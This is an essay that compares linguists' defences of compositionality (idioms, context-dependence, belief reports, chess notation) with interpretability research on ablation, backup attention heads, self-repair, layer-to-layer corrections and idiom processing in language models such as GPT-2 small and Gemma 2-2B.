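"Mary kicked the bucket" can mean that Mary died, which nobody could work out from "kick" and "bucket". The usual way to defend compositionality is to list the phrase in the dictionary as a single unit. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has about 25,000 idioms, so this adds many entries that speakers have to learn separately. The phrase also still needs its ordinary structure, because it can mean that Mary literally kicked a bucket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another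 defence, that the idiomatic meaning is a metaphor that has become conventional. This keeps the literal meaning compositional, but the principle then no longer covers what most speakers mean by the phrase.

Listing does not work for "the more, the better". As Wang and colleagues point out, this phrase expresses a condition that is not in any of its words, and "the taller, the stronger" follows the same pattern with different words. The rule of combination can supply the extra meaning. In the homomorphism equation, the operation G for this construction would take two comparatives and make the second depend on the first. This is fully compositional, but a theory with a special rule for every construction explains little about how speakers understand new ones.

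### A painted leaf

The philosopher Charles Travis imagined a brown Japanese maple leaf that someone has painted green. "This leaf is green" seems true if the speaker is sorting leaves for a decoration, and false if they are trying to identify the tree. The words, the structure and the leaf are the same both times.

One could give "green" a hidden parameter that settles whether paint counts, but one would then have to explain how the situation sets it. Other words probably need such parameters too, and radical contextualists hold that nearly all words depend on context in this way. If every word could take the entire situation as a parameter, compositionality would become trivial, a danger that Baltag and colleagues acknowledge.

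Others hold that the painted leaf is green on both occasions, and that calling it green to a botanist is merely misleading. This contradicts speakers' judgements about what is true, which are most of the evidence available to test a theory of meaning. A third response is that the words determine only part of what the speaker says, and the listener fills in the rest. Compositionality still holds on this view, but the compositional meaning no longer determines whether the sentence is true.

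### Marbles and beliefs

The linguist Barbara Partee described a speaker who drops ten marbles. The speaker could report "I found all but one of them" or "I found nine of them", and both would be true in the same circumstances. But adding "It is probably under the sofa" sounds natural after the first report and odd after the second.

Compositionality can be preserved by including in a sentence's meaning what later pronouns can refer to, as Groenendijk and Stokhof did in the example of the man who whistles. In the marble example, the word "one" lets a later pronoun refer to the missing marble, but "nine" does not. Sentences with the same truth conditions can then differ in meaning.

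Synonyms are an even harder problem for compositionality in belief reports. Carla may believe that biblioklepts steal without believing that book thieves steal, although the two expressions mean the same. Global compositionality could allow for this difference because one expression is a single word and the other is a phrase, but it doesn't help with "Cicero" and "Tully", which are both single words for the same man.

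Some philosophers conclude that no two expressions are exact synonyms, which makes compositionality true but trivial. Some add a hidden parameter to "believes" that reflects how Carla thinks of the people in question, though nothing in the spoken sentence corresponds to it. Others hold that the two reports are equally true and differ only in what they suggest. A few give up compositionality for such reports but keep rules that compute a meaning for every sentence.

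### Chess notation

A system can give up compositionality without becoming hard to use, as standard chess notation shows. The letters a to h name the columns of the board, the numerals 1 to 8 name the rows, and N stands for a knight. "Nb5" records that a knight moves to b5, but leaves out where it comes from.

Suppose White begins one chess game by moving a knight to c3, and another by moving the same knight to a3. In both games White's next move is written "Nb5". The symbols and their arrangement are identical, but the knight comes from c3 in the first game and from a3 in the second. If the meaning of an entry is the move it records, the notation is not compositional.

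Chess notation is productive and systematic even though the meaning of a line depends on more than its parts. Anyone who knows the notation can follow a game they have never seen, and someone who understands "Nb5" and "Qc4" will also understand "Qb5" and "Nc4". Readers can work out what each line means because they know the starting position and keep track of every move.

We can defend compositionality in the same ways here. If "N" refers to a particular knight, as "I" refers to a particular speaker, its meaning depends on the whole game so far. If "Nb5" means only that some knight moves to b5, the notation is compositional, but its meanings no longer determine which move took place.

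### Removing one component at a time

A network component's contribution can depend on what other components are doing, much as the chess move recorded by "Nb5" depends on earlier moves. Researchers often measure a component's contribution by ablation. They replace its output with zeros, an average or its output on another text, and record how the model's answer changes. Ablation can mislead when components interact.

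Let A and B be two components that are either on (1) or off (0). The table gives the output of two imaginary networks.

| Components that are on | Redundant pair | Reversing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | −2 |
| A only | 1 | 2 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the redundant pair, either component alone keeps the output at 1, so removing only A or only B doesn't change it. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both destroys the output.

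For the reversing pair, suppose the output scores how much a reviewer liked a film, A detects praise, and B detects sarcasm. Praise raises the score by 2 in a sincere review and lowers it by 2 in a sarcastic one. If half of the reviews with praise are sarcastic, removing A changes the score of every review with praise by 2 but leaves the average score unchanged.

Formulas for the two outputs make the problem clearer:

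redundant pair = A + B − AB

reversing pair = 2A − 4AB

The term containing AB is an interaction term, which covers whatever the separate effects of A and B leave out. Its coefficient is the output with both components on, minus the output with only A on, minus the output with only B on, plus the output with neither on. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the redundant pair and −2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −4 for the reversing pair.

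The formulas also give each component an exact role. In the redundant pair, the effect of B is 1 − A, which is zero when A is on. In the reversing pair, the effect of A is 2 − 4B. Each effect depends on the state of the other component, much as the meaning of "green" depends on a hidden parameter.

Removing components in pairs does not always show what they do. If any one of three components is enough to produce a behavior, removing any two leaves the behavior unchanged, and only removing all three stops it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and more than 10^43 combinations in total, too many to test.

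### Finding the backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid most of this work when researchers already know some of the important components. They remove each other component twice, once with the known set in place and once without it, and measure how much the damage grows. In the redundant pair, removing B causes no damage while A is present and damage of 1 after A is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect on the output equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including triples and larger combinations, but their method does not show how much each combination contributes.

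They also prove that an unused backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component if researchers consider only its activation, its local influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone. The two have the same Fregean value when the only contexts are ordinary runs, but removing the known set of components adds a context in which their values differ.

The main example is a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help copy that name to the output. Without them, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" changes by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals would suggest.

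Gong and colleagues then ranked the other heads by how much their importance grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

### Self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the predicted word, and how much that score fell when they removed the layer. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer had directly raised it, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of information.

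Removing an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the predicted word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network and would have been an obvious explanation for these backups.

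The change in the MLPs does not require any backup. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. McGrath and colleagues warn that such erasing components may have no clear meaning in terms of the model's input, since they respond to the model's internal computations. They also ask whether an answer should be attributed to the layer that produces it in the intact model or to the circuits that would compensate for that layer's loss.

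Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. Later layers often compensated for the missing head, but partially and irregularly. On some tokens they overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. The neurons that compensated most also varied from token to token. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

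Some of the repair came from no particular component. Before making a prediction, a model rescales its final vector according to the vector's length. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If the removal also makes the vector slightly shorter, and rescaling therefore multiplies everything by 1.02, the score becomes 9.69. The model has recovered 0.19 even though the outputs of the other components are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. They caution that removals can put a model in states that no input produces, and that some self-repair may be a side effect of this.

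They also offer a speculative explanation for the rest. Each layer may improve on a draft of the answer held in the current state, so the first head able to do a job does it, and later heads do it only if it is still undone. The backup heads in the "Mary" circuit do copy names in other texts, and they also start copying when they receive the internal state that normally reaches the main heads. If this explanation is right, an early head's output carries both a name and a sign that the job is done. That output would then need an enriched meaning, as does the sentence that leaves a marble available for a later pronoun.

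### Removal as a change of dose

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In their account, the compensating components respond to the main ones in a fixed way, whether or not anything is removed. They tested this on four language models judging whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the detail that made it false. In every model, one or two neurons (the core) carried just over half of the signal that separated the two answers.

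Ahmad and colleagues place every possible activation of a core neuron on a scale called the dose, λ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, 6 is a dose of 1, the midpoint of 4 is a dose of 0, and 2 is a dose of −1. Switching the neuron off sets its activation to 0, which is a dose of −2. This pushes the signal further towards "false" than the false partner does, instead of removing it. For the false statement the scale runs the other way, so switching the neuron off is a dose of +2 and strengthens the signal. An ordinary ablation therefore changes the signal by an amount that the experimenter did not choose.

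The contribution of a later component to the right answer followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in an ordinary run, 1 when the core is neutral and 4 when the core's signal is reversed. This is the reversing pair again, except that the core's effect is graded instead of all-or-nothing. A backup that does nothing in ordinary runs fits the same formula, with own = 1 and γ = −1.

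Of 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A component that appears to start compensating may therefore be following the same rule as before.

The evidence for a single explanation covers fewer cases than the claim. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the relationship was linear only between the ordinary dose and its reversal. On the "Mary" circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. In the four larger models, the alignment between a component's weights and the core's partly predicted the size of γ. This suggests that γ is a property of the network and not of the experiment, but the alignment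 predicted the component's ordinary contribution about as well.

### Corrections in ordinary runs

Layers also counteract each other even in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, the vectors of neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have a length of 10, the second cancels about 2 units of the first. The vectors of layers further apart showed no such opposition.

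Training produces this pattern. In one model, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. Numbers, dates and punctuation, which depend heavily on the surrounding text, received more corrections than words such as "sustainability".

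A label for one layer's output may describe something that the next layer partly deletes. One remedy is to treat neighbouring layers as a single part, much as a dictionary gives an idiom its own entry. Patrawala and colleagues see an advantage in transcoders that span several layers, because these can describe what remains after the deletion. However, this description no longer shows the original output and its partial deletion as separate steps.

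### Idioms inside language models

How a network processes idioms is evidence about which of linguists' defenses of compositionality fits it. Verna Dankers, Christopher Lucas and Ivan Titov (2022) studied idioms in machine translation, and *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) cites their work as evidence that models treat idioms much like single words. Gomes examined how this might happen in Gemma 2-2B, a small language model.

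The method compares "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy" and with near misses such as "That was a slice of cake". By layer 4, the model's vector at the end of the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to the vector for "That was easy". The near misses stayed below about 0.45. Gomes then replaced parts of the idiom's computation with parts from a near miss to see which ones the figurative meaning depended on. In most cases, attention heads in layers 0 to 2 combined the words, and the figurative meaning formed in layers 3 to 5, nearly always at the idiom's last word.

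A few heads carried out much of this processing for many idioms. One head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight that Gomes tested, but it had no general way of recognising an idiom. Its query from "bucket" matched its key from "kicked" with a score of 72, but its key from "missed" with only 10. Its query from "boat" scored 70 with "missed" and 18 with "kicked". The model seems to use the same look-up procedure across idioms but store a separate match for each pair of words, so, like the dictionary, it needs one entry per idiom.

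An idiom's literal meaning remains available to a language model alongside the figurative one. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Qwen models sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuing with "old" or "sick" fits the figurative meaning, while "angry" fits the literal one. They used 245 idioms and ran their main analysis on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

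Overwriting the attention output at the idiom's words in one early layer lowered the probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. Early layers therefore retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. In later layers, the two meanings took partly separate routes. The figurative meaning passed mainly through the vector at "because", while information passed directly from the idiom to the prediction favoured the literal meaning. When an earlier sentence made the literal meaning appropriate, the early layers still retrieved some of the figurative meaning, and attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the prediction toward the literal one.

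So the model treats an idiom both as a unit and as separate parts, and uses context to choose between the two readings. This combines two of the ways linguists have defended compositionality. Both studies replaced internal states, which carries the risk that Rushing and Nanda describe. Oh and colleagues also chose idioms with a plausible literal meaning, so the competition between meanings may be weaker for other idioms.

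### The wrong parts, or no tidy parts

These findings may mean that the network has clear parts but researchers have drawn the boundaries in the wrong places. The three main heads and eight backups in the "Mary" circuit would then be one part whose job is to copy a name, just as "kick the bucket" is one entry. The findings may instead mean that the network has no clear parts, and that what each component does depends on so many others that any division leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

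If the first reading is right, a better grouping should give short descriptions that stay accurate under new removals. Gong and colleagues' results partly support this. Adding the heads they found to the known circuit reduced their measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The grouping also seems specific, since their ranking no longer picked out the backups when they removed other sets of three heads chosen to do similar damage. The first reading is also more plausible if a component's dependence on others follows a simple rule, as in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments. "Opposes the core's signal" is a usable description even though it mentions another component.

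On the second reading, groups would keep growing as researchers added components to repair their descriptions, or would change from one input to the next. The varying neurons in Rushing and Nanda's study give some support to this reading, although an undiscovered simple rule might explain the variation. Researchers can always remove a counterexample by merging components, so a fair comparison has to penalize the length of each part's description.

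Joint removals offer a more direct test. Researchers could choose a grouping, estimate its pairwise interactions on some texts, and then predict what happens on new texts when they remove several groups together. If a few pairwise terms predict the results well, the original parts were probably the wrong ones. If the predictions stay poor until the researchers add most of the triples and larger combinations, the network probably does not divide neatly at that level of detail. The result may differ between models. For example, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the corrections between neighbouring layers, and Patrawala and colleagues suspect that these models' use of dropout may be the reason.
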